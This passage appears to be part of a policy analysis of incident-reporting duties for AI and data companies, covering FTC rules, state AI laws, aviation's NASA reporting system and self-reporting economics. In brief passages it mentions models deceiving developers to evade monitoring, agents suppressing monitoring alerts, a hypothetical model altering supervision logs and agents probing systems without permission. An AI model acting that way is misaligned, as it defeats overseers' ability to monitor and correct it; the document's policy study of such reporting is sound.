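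The FTC enforces two similar reporting duties for businesses that other federal rules mostly don't cover. One, the Health Breach Notification Rule, applies to health apps and similar services outside the main medical privacy law. It might apply to a chatbot that pulls in a user's medical records. Sharing health data without the user's permission counts as a breach, even if no one hacked the company. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the company must notify the FTC at the same time as it notifies them, within 60 days of discovering the breach. It can report smaller breaches once a year. The company describes what happened, what kinds of information were involved and how many people were affected, and the FTC has published a list of the breaches reported to it. The rule dates from 2009, but the FTC first enforced it in 2023, against the drug discount company GoodRx.

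The Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage brokers and payday lenders. Since May 2024 they have had 30 days to tell the FTC when someone obtains unencrypted information about at least 500 customers. They must give the number of people affected, the types of information, the dates if known and a general description of the event. The FTC said it intended to publish the notices.

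These duties let enforcers penalize companies for failing to report an incident. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers and didn't disclose the breach for a year, although the FTC was already investigating an earlier one. In 2018 it paid $148 million to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia, and a jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing the FTC. The attorneys general didn't have to prove that the stolen data had hurt anyone, because failing to give notice was a violation.

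Data breach laws don't cover a chatbot's harmful answers, although they have been compared with the December 2025 letter's request for notice to harmed users. A company that leaked the diet conversations of the fourteen-year-old in the earlier example might have to notify an attorney general within weeks, but it has no such duty when its chatbot gives her the diet advice.

### Orders that make one company report

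The FTC can also write a reporting duty into a settlement. After learning that Uber had concealed a breach, it revised its proposed settlement with the company to require reports of certain future breaches, with possible civil penalties for failing to report. Many of its later data security orders contain a similar clause. Typically, the company must report to the FTC soon after notifying any other government body, and must describe the facts, the causes if known and the repairs.

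The 2020 order against Facebook, now Meta, goes further. It followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained users' data through a quiz app. Facebook must report within 30 days of discovering that an outside party, such as an app developer, has obtained or used the data of 500 or more users in violation of Facebook's platform terms, even if the misuse breaks no breach notification law. It must then send updates every 30 days until it has finished investigating and fixing the problem. The order lasts twenty years.

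The clause applies only when Facebook has "verified or otherwise confirmed" the misuse, so suspicion alone doesn't start the reporting period. This spares the FTC many false alarms, but it also lets a company delay a report by investigating slowly.

An order against a chatbot company could borrow this design. For example, it might require the company to report within 30 days whenever it has reason to believe that its product contributed to a child's serious injury. Unlike the FTC's 2025 study, such an order would create a continuing duty to report. But the duty would apply only to the company that settled, not to its competitors, and only after the FTC had built a case strong enough to make the company settle.

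### Colorado repeals one duty and creates another

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI that makes important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, developers would have had to disclose known risks of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering them. Businesses that used the systems would also have had to notify the attorney general if they discovered that a system had discriminated. The attorney general would also have enforced the law.

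Colorado's duty to report to the attorney general never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The old law had been due to take effect on June 30. The privacy group EPIC lists the reports to the attorney general among the requirements that legislators removed. Critics had argued that the old law's obligations would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

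The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives the attorney general sole power to enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and requires developers to keep compliance records for three years. The attorney general can request those records, but first needs some reason to suspect the company. A developer that finds its hiring software rejecting older applicants no longer has to report the problem, which would have given the attorney general such a reason.

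Fifteen days after signing the repeal, Polis signed a chatbot law that also takes effect in January 2027. The law requires operators to report every year to the attorney general's office on their protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The official summary mentions no duty to report what happened to any user, so the attorney general could learn that a company tells its chatbot to recommend a hotline without learning of cases where the chatbot failed to do so.

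### Critical safety incidents in New York and California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) regulates developers of the most powerful AI models. The bill the legislature first passed would have required them to report incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency division within 72 hours, according to a *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. They amended it in early 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

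Reports will now go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
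- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The deception category doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. The category might cover events like the one OpenAI disclosed, in which agents inside the company suppressed monitoring alerts. The company's lawyers would still have to decide whether the event showed a greater catastrophic risk.

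The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If engineers find on Monday morning that a model has been altering the logs used to supervise it, and their findings support a reasonable belief that this meets the definition, the report is due on Thursday morning, even if the internal investigation takes another month. The Facebook order would allow more time because its deadline runs only from when an incident is confirmed. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

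The form will cover only four things: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. It won't cover the model version, the safeguards in place or the cause, all of which the FTC could learn through its 2025 order. The office can make rules requiring more information after an incident. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only the developers' reports.

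The attorney general can sue a large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to report. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report, but the act's penalty clause doesn't mention them. The financial services office, which collects the reports, can also fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a registration statement.

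California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or less in an emergency. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Although companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, employees can take warnings about catastrophic dangers to the attorney general.

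The two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. That definition excludes most of the harm that consumer protection enforcers have been investigating. For example, a chatbot can encourage one teenager's suicide without threatening fifty people or escaping anyone's control.

California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. California's emergency office must issue its first summary by January 1, 2027, and New York's office by a year later. In early December 2026, therefore, nobody outside government could say how many reports, if any, California had received.

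### Counting referrals and auditing chatbots

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), separately requires operators of these chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. Operators must describe their protocols for suicidal users and say how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office must post the data online. The law gives the office no power to punish anyone, but people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

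The referral count could mislead. Suppose teenagers send 100,000 messages that call for a hotline referral. At the rates Common Sense Media measured, the count would be 33,000 for the older ChatGPT and 23,000 for ChatGPT for Teens. A reader might conclude from the lower count that fewer teenagers were in crisis, when the chatbot had missed more of their messages. To interpret the count, the office would also need to know how many messages called for a referral.

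SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, adds many more duties for chatbots that children can use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and most of the duties begin on July 1, 2027, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). It leaves SB 243's annual reports in place, since its title lists only a different section of SB 243 for amendment (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026).

California requires companion chatbot operators to let third parties report child safety incidents to them. The attorney general must also open a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots by January 1, 2028. Independent auditors will at first review the larger operators, generally by January 2029 and then every two years, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Each operator must send the attorney general a summary of its audit. Prosecutors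 can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

An earlier version of the bill, from June, would have required annual audits and sent the full reports to the attorney general, who could have shared them with other prosecutors for enforcement and with researchers under confidentiality agreements. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) records that a coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce opposed the bill unless legislators made its duties less burdensome. Under the final law, the attorney general can obtain a full audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

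If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years and notify a parent if practicable, but it doesn't have to notify the attorney general. The record-keeping requirement would still have helped in a case like Character.AI's, where a sale and users' deletions threatened the evidence. But the attorney general would learn of the records only if the parent complained, a journalist called or the records appeared in an audit.

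Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). None of these laws appears to require companies to report individual injuries to an attorney general. One of two Virginia bills would have given companies 15 days to report to the attorney general any known death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency linked to their chatbot. The attorney general could have sought up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Legislators sent both bills to the commission for study instead of passing them.

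### Who receives, who enforces and what stays secret

The table leaves out Colorado's repealed duty and the Virginia bill. Its last column covers restrictions on using a report against the company that made it or on obtaining the information.

| Law or order | Trigger | Deadline | Receiver | Enforcer | Confidentiality | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California breach law | Notice to more than 500 residents | 15 days after notifying them | Attorney general | Attorney general, injured customers | Letters published | None stated |
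| FTC health breach rule | Breach affecting 500 or more people | 60 days | FTC | FTC | Breaches listed publicly | None stated |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Data of 500 or more customers taken | 30 days | FTC | FTC | FTC intended to publish notices | None stated |
| Facebook order | Confirmed misuse of 500 or more users' data | 30 days, then updates | FTC | FTC | Company may claim confidentiality | None stated |
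| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Financial services department | Attorney general | Exempt from public records law | None on enforcement |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Emergency services office | Attorney general | Exempt from public records law | None on enforcement |
| California SB 243 | Calendar | Yearly from July 2027 | Suicide prevention office | Injured people | Data published | No personal data collected |
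| Adam's Law | Audit | Every two years | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, harmed children | Full audit confidential | Full audit only for cause |
| Colorado chatbot law | Calendar | Yearly | Attorney general | Attorney general | Operators need not disclose confidential information | None stated |

The breach rules and FTC orders have the same office receive reports and enforce the rules, while the laws on frontier models split these jobs between offices. The split could make late reports harder to punish. If a developer reports an incident to New York's financial services department ten days late, the department can see the delay, but the attorney general would have to bring any case and may not learn of the delay unless the department forwards the report.

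### Why legislators chose other agencies

In a veto message on a stricter chatbot bill, reproduced in a California Legislature analysis, Newsom wrote that SB 243's reports to public health officials would help policymakers understand how companion chatbots might affect mental health. For that research, an epidemiologist can compare referral counts with hospital admissions, whereas a prosecutor looks for a company that broke the law.

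New York legislators moved the reports to a financial regulator to match California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's reports go to an emergency office, though, so matching its law doesn't explain that choice. In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but this objection concerns the duties more than who receives the reports.

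Experience and money may better explain why these offices receive the reports. Banks and insurers have for years reported cyberattacks to New York's financial services department under a 72-hour deadline, and the RAISE Act charges large developers for the new office's costs. California's emergency office already houses the state's cybersecurity centre and can alert other agencies at any hour. If someone were using a stolen model to attack a hospital, warning the hospital would be more urgent than filing a lawsuit.

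Virginia's commission found that attorneys general often have too few resources for their many duties, and that the state had no oversight agency with the technical expertise to carry out an AI law. It proposed sending reports of adverse incidents to the state's health and behavioural health departments, and leaving penalties and the investigation of violations to the attorney general. The behavioural health department would also gather data from local public clinics on mental health crises linked to digital products, so it could check companies' reports against a source they didn't control.

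None of these explanations depends on a promise that a company can report safely. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general. In California, the attorney general or the emergency office can share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The exemptions keep reports from journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers who file records requests, but they don't provide limited-use protection, so a developer's lawyer should still assume that the attorney general may read the report.

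A separate receiver may still encourage somewhat fuller reports. Its staff will probably ask what went wrong and who else is at risk before which law was broken, and a company that deals with the staff regularly may come to trust them. There is no evidence yet either way, because New York's office hasn't started and California hasn't published its first summary.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

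In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that aimed to limit state AI laws and singled out Colorado's. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the federal government joined a lawsuit in which Elon Musk's company xAI argued that Colorado's 2024 law was unconstitutional, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Colorado then replaced the law, but in May Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the case could still delay the replacement.

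Chatbot laws about children are better protected from this pressure because the order made an exception for child safety. JCOTS suggests that several states concentrated on minors for that reason. That focus may have skewed what states will learn toward harms to minors. For example, most of Adam's Law would not cover the case of the 76-year-old from New Jersey who died on his way to meet a chatbot.

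Congress could go further than the president. The SAFE BOTs Act would block state laws on the chatbot matters it covers, and the draft FRONTIER Act would override some state AI laws. Neither had become law by early December 2026. The House had passed another bill, the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and offer crisis resources to minors.

New York's office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow those standards is treated as complying with the state's incident reporting rule, but it must send New York a copy of every report, and it violates New York law if it fails to meet the federal standards. A voluntary federal standard, such as the one that three agencies published in October, could therefore bind a developer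 that opted in, if New York designated it.

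## Aviation's separation of safety reports from punishment

None of the state AI laws guarantees that a company's incident report won't help an attorney general sue it. Pilots in the United States have had a version of that guarantee for fifty years. The government adopted it after a fatal crash and a first attempt that pilots did not trust.

### The crash of TWA flight 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. When the plane was 44 miles from the airport, a controller had cleared it for the approach without giving the crew a minimum altitude. The pilots concluded they could descend straight to 1,800 feet, although their chart called for 3,400 feet on that stretch, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*.

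Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They discovered the error after landing and reported it to United's new internal programme, which promised pilots anonymity and no punishment. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that United sent a notice to all its pilots but had no way to share the lesson with other airlines.

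The FAA had also received warnings before the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that United had contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles and believed that controllers would handle the approach differently in future. The NTSB's accident report, which the FAA (2022) has put online, also describes a letter that TWA sent to the FAA in July 1970, calling the confusion over such clearances potentially disastrous. The FAA issued a notice cautioning its controllers that December but cancelled it six months later. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act in time among the factors that contributed to the crash. A shared reporting system could have carried United's warning to TWA's pilots, but it would not have made the FAA act on warnings it already had.

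Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that people had not reported unsafe conditions to the FAA or the airlines because they feared punishment. The witnesses asked the FAA for a reporting system that gave immunity to anyone who reported a hazard.

### Why NASA took over the reports

The FAA started its own programme in the spring of 1975. It promised not to use a report against the person who sent it, and it waived discipline for timely reports unless they involved an accident, a crime, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. William Reynard, who directed the system that replaced the FAA's programme, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots and others in aviation still had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that could punish them.

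In August 1975 the FAA agreed to let NASA, which had no power to discipline anyone, receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, with funding from the FAA. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, 1976).

The FAA had already offered immunity before NASA became involved, so the change of receiver looks like a natural experiment. But Reynard gives no report count for the FAA's own programme, so his account can't show how much the change increased reporting. He also had an interest in the new system's reputation. The FAA's decision to give up control is better evidence, because agencies seldom give up control of information they pay for, and the FAA did so because it had concluded that people would report more to NASA.

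### What happens to a report

A pilot describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. On a flight in California, the pilot briefly entered restricted airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so the pilot heard permission to enter when the controller had said to stay out. Nothing dangerous followed, but the pilot had broken a rule and filed a report with NASA.

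Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can report anything they think is unsafe, from a near collision to a confusing chart, even if no one broke a rule. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and an analyst may call the sender with questions.

The sender's name and contact details are on a separate strip of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts remove the names of people, airlines and aircraft from the rest, and NASA destroys the original. NASA then has no name to give the FAA or anyone else. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

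The limited-use rule, 14 CFR 91.25, dates from 1979. It bars the FAA from using the reports or "information derived therefrom" in enforcement cases, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA can still open a case about a reported event using other evidence, such as radar data showing an aircraft where it should not have been.

The pilot can then use the returned strip to claim a waiver. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot:

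- broke the rule inadvertently
- reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it
- has had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence

The FAA narrowed the waiver of penalties in 1979 after a dispute over whether it should exist at all. Reynard thought a broader waiver would eventually have ended the reporting programme. He also thought a reporting system could succeed without a waiver, but that it needed limits on how the enforcer uses the reports.

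The protections depend on what happened:

| Event in the report | Does NASA remove the names? | Can the FAA use the report in enforcement? | Can the reporter get the waiver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard without a violation | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Inadvertent violation | Yes | No | Yes, if they meet the other conditions |
| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | Yes | No | No |
| Accident | No; it goes to the NTSB and the FAA | Yes | No |
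| Crime | No; it goes to the Justice Department and the FAA | Yes | No |

A crash therefore still leads to an investigation and possibly a penalty, whatever the crew told NASA.

### What fifty years of reports have produced

By April 2026 the ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports.

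Some alerts lead to small, cheap repairs. In 2023 NASA passed on a concern that markings at Los Angeles airport could lead crews to mistake a closed area of pavement for a taxiway. The airport agreed to repaint and enlarge the X on the pavement and move it closer to the runway. Another alert that year led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed aircraft circling in different directions while waiting near the same navigation beacon. The FAA said it would correct the charts.

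NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard. Billings and colleagues found that NASA sent 130 alerts in the first quarter and received 108 replies, and that recipients were taking action on 70 of the alerts. NASA had not yet heard of any action on nearly half the alerts.

Like consumer complaints, the reports don't measure how common a hazard is, and NASA warns against treating them as a representative sample. Intake fell from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is weak evidence about safety. NASA also doesn't verify the reports. Its analysts may question the sender but may not contact anyone else to check the account. Fewer than 20 percent of reports go into the main database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

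The numbers also do not show how much the protections matter. AOPA said in 2018 that about 42 percent of reports had nothing to do with an infraction, so many people file without needing a waiver, though the others may have wanted one. Reynard concedes that nobody can count the accidents the system prevented.

### Hospitals and the patient safety privilege

Health care borrowed the idea of confidential reporting from aviation but gave it broader legal protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a patient safety organisation, which studies such reports and advises its members. The analysis is then privileged, so patients' lawyers and most government agencies can't obtain it or use it as evidence, with narrow exceptions. A family suing over an overdose can still get the patient's medical record, but it generally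 can't use the hospital's confidential analysis of why the nurse gave the wrong dose.

Many hospitals have used the privilege. In 2019 the federal health department's inspector general reported that 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. This finding reflects the hospitals' opinions and does not measure injuries prevented. National sharing developed more slowly, with the national database publishing its first figures only in 2019, fourteen years after Congress passed the law.

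Courts have also disagreed with hospitals about what the privilege covers. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that the federal law did not shield reports of adverse incidents that patients had a right to see under the state's constitution. A hospital could therefore write a frank report believing it was privileged and later have to give it to the patient's lawyer.

### Pilots and AI companies

The FAA can make a valuable promise to a pilot because it controls much of what the pilot fears, especially the loss of a licence. No single office can offer an AI company as much. Even if the FTC and all fifty attorneys general agreed never to use a company's report against it, parents could still sue over a child's death, and their lawyers could demand the report in discovery. Only legislation like the patient safety law could block such demands, and it would deprive bereaved families of useful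 evidence.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that in cybersecurity, this fear sometimes leads insurers and their customers to prefer lawyers to safety engineers after an attack, and leads companies to bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper predicts the same for AI.

Anonymity would also be harder to preserve because only a handful of companies develop the most powerful models, whereas a pilot who strayed into restricted airspace is one of hundreds of thousands of pilots. If an anonymous report described a cybersecurity test with 10,000 agents, people in the industry would think of OpenAI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests replacing free-text accounts with categories broad enough for each to contain several reports. With so few companies, the categories might have to be very broad, and the reports would lose much of the explanation that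 makes a pilot's account useful.

The FAA's waiver would fit companies badly too. It covers inadvertent mistakes by people who have had no violations in the past five years. Cutting a safety evaluation to one week, as Florida alleges OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is a deliberate choice. A company with hundreds of millions of users may also struggle to go five years without a violation.

An engineer in an AI laboratory is a closer match for the pilot. An engineer might forget to block internet access before a test, then notice an agent starting to log in to a real hospital's website and stop it within a minute. The hospital would have lost nothing, so it would have little to sue over. The engineer would be available to explain what went wrong, and other laboratories may be about to make the same mistake. Reynard gave similar reasons for studying aviation incidents instead of waiting for accidents: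 incidents are more frequent, the people involved survive them, and most create no liability.

Near misses still carry some legal risk for an AI company. California is already using OpenAI's disclosures about its agents in a lawsuit, and investors might sue if a company hid such events. But much of the risk comes from government offices, and a statute can restrict their powers. A limited-use rule would therefore protect a company better after a near miss in the laboratory than after a teenager's death.

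Current reporting laws miss many such events. California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara. OpenAI did notify European authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share lessons with competitors.

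### A separate receiver for AI incidents

For years, AI researchers have proposed something like NASA's role. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested that a neutral third party collect incident reports from companies under non-disclosure agreements and remove identifying details. It also identified the main obstacle, which is that a company that shares an incident gets bad publicity while everyone else benefits.

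In 2024 John Croxton and colleagues, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a voluntary federal AI Incident Reporting Hub modelled partly on the ASRS. A later memo on the hub, ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), proposes letting people disclose their names to the hub's staff alone. It argues that existing AI incident databases, which can't legally guarantee confidentiality, mostly collect cases that the media have already covered. Confidentiality might encourage individual employees to report. But a company that reported its own failure would still take a risk for little direct gain, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA may avoid a fine.

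In August 2026 an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed its own reporting system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report cases in which an AI system breaks into another organisation's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. The draft also covers near misses, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*. Government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

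The pilot writing for CircleID objects that such an exchange will earn trust only if its confidential reports produce public lessons. NASA has a similar worry that airlines running their own reporting programmes may suppress information that makes them look bad, and that the rest of the industry never learns from what they keep to themselves. United's 1974 notice, for example, went to its own pilots and not to the rest of the industry.

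### A barrier between receiving and enforcing staff

*Beyond Training* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to separate the EU's AI incident reporting from liability and create independent investigators, as in aviation. The paper warns that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The main objection for the United States is practical, since Congress would have to create and fund an investigator with rare technical skills, and companies could still be sued with evidence from other sources.

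A barrier inside an existing agency would be cheaper. The FTC could have its technologists receive incident reports and forbid them to pass anything to the lawyers who bring cases. Congress once placed a similar restriction on the FTC's line-of-business statistics. But the same commissioners would supervise both groups, and companies would have to trust them to keep the barrier in place during a scandal, when pilots did not trust a similar promise from the FAA in 1975.

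### Limits on how enforcers use reports

Connecticut is about to test limited-use protection at a consumer protection agency. From 2027 to 2030, its Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent organisations to check whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. The state can't use evidence from these checks in its own enforcement, but people can use it in certain lawsuits over injury or property damage, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026).

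Connecticut gives up its own case but lets victims pursue theirs, which is almost the opposite of the hospital privilege, which mainly keeps evidence from injured patients' lawyers. Connecticut's arrangement is fairer to victims, but it leaves companies exposed to the lawsuits they may fear most. Participation is also voluntary, and the organisations can't demand access to companies that stay out. The pilot covers the organisations' checks of models, so it will give only indirect evidence about incident reports.

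Others would reduce penalties instead of restricting evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for serious cases and bad faith. Kara's brief recommends pilot schemes to reward early, candid reports. A safe harbour that covers grave harm lets a company escape punishment by confessing first, but one that excludes it gives companies the least reason to be candid about the incidents that matter most. Aviation accepts that loss of candour by excluding accidents, and relies on wreckage, flight recorders and professional investigators instead.

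### Mandatory and voluntary reports together

Most of the recent proposals combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase argue for this in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, one of several 2024 proposals that *Certified Safe* (2024) cites. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

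Proposals differ on whether reporting near misses should be mandatory. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, an advocate named Jeanmarie suggests requiring reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but leaving reports of near misses voluntary. Kara would also require reports of near misses, including those in training and internal use.

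A voluntary system misses whatever companies would prefer to hide, but a mandatory one may collect more reports with less useful information in each. Reynard argued that people who have to report tend to give superficial answers because they distrust how the government will use them, while volunteers usually want someone to solve the problem. If a company ran thousands of agents and had to report every attempt to get around a restriction, a new office could also receive more reports in a week than its staff could read in a year.

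European aviation suggests that a duty to report can coexist with protection from punishment. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires reports of some events and invites reports of others. For both, it provides for removing identities and for "just culture", a policy of not punishing honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents. But just culture mainly protects individual pilots, controllers and mechanics, whereas Article 73 puts the duty on companies. Engineers whose jobs were protected might tell their managers everything, but the company's lawyers would still decide how much to report to the government.

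## Research on reporting one's own violations to an enforcer

Before a company reports an incident to an office that can sue it, its lawyers weigh the likely consequences of reporting against those of staying silent. Economists and legal scholars have studied that choice since the 1990s, mostly among polluters and more recently among victims of cyberattacks. Nobody appears to have run a comparable study of AI developers, so the evidence about them is indirect.

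### When reporting costs less than silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which an agency catches only some of those who break the law. Suppose a company has already broken it. If the company stays silent, the agency finds out with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *F*, so silence costs *pF* on average. If the company reports itself, it pays a smaller sanction, *s*, for certain. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about average costs, reports when

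*s* ≤ *pF*

If an agency has a 10 percent chance of catching a hypothetical AI company and would impose a $50 million penalty, staying silent costs the company $5 million on average. The company would therefore report itself if the agency charged companies that come forward $4 million.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages. The agency saves money because it doesn't have to detect the companies that report. Those companies also face a small, certain sanction instead of a large, uncertain one, which anyone who dislikes risk will welcome. The discount need not encourage lawbreaking. If the agency set *s* just under $5 million, a company considering a violation would expect to pay almost as much as without the discount.

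Reporting becomes less attractive if injured people can also sue. Suppose they would win $20 million whenever the facts came out, whether through a report or through detection. Reporting would then cost the company $24 million, while silence would have an expected cost of 0.1 × $70 million, or $7 million. The company would stay silent unless *p*, the probability of detection, exceeded 24/70, or about 0.34.

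| Version of the example | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private lawsuits | $4 million | $5 million | Report |
| $20 million in lawsuits | $24 million | $7 million | Silence |
| Lawsuits, and the agency waives its whole penalty | $20 million | $7 million | Silence |
| Lawsuits, but only a 10 percent chance that a report reaches the plaintiffs | $6 million | $7 million | Report |
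| Lawsuits, and a 40 percent chance of detection | $24 million | $28 million | Report |
| Lawsuits, and a $250 million penalty if caught | $24 million | $27 million | Report |

Even if the agency waives its entire penalty, reporting costs the company $13 million more than staying silent, because the agency can't reduce the cost of lawsuits brought by others. It would have to pay the company to make reporting worthwhile. The agency would do better to catch more of the companies that stay silent or to punish them much more heavily. Otherwise, it needs a law that keeps plaintiffs from getting the reports.

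In the example, such a law leaves injured people no worse off. They have a 10 percent chance of learning the facts whether the company reports confidentially or stays silent, and a report at least lets the agency get the fault fixed. They would be worse off if the law also covered evidence about incidents that were going to come out anyway, such as a death that police are already investigating.

An AI company also faces more than one enforcer. Suppose the $50 million consists of $5 million penalties in ten states. If one attorney general waives its penalty in return for a report and the other nine then learn of the incident, reporting costs the company $65 million, including the lawsuits. One state's promise therefore gives the company very little reason to report unless the other states join it. The company must also guess *s*, since an office can talk to a company for months and then sue,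 as Kentucky did with Character.AI.

### Companies that would rather not know

Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done, but a large factory may have to search for its violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, examined why it might choose not to. The factory can't find out what needs fixing without searching, but a search produces documents that an agency can demand and that employees can testify about. If an internal audit raised the chance of detection in the example from 10 to 30 percent, the average penalty would rise from $5 million to $15 million.

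Their remedy is to lower the fine to the extent that the company's own investigation helped the agency find the violation. In the example, a fine of about $16.7 million would bring the average back to $5 million. The company could qualify without reporting anything, but the agency would have to judge how much the audit had contributed to its case, which could be hard to do fairly.

AI companies face the same problem when they decide whether to search their chat logs for conversations that encouraged self-harm, because a company that has searched has more to hand over under orders like the FTC's. Under Pfaff and Sanchirico's rule, an enforcer that used the search results to build a case would seek a smaller penalty than it would from a company that had avoided searching.

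### What polluters confessed to
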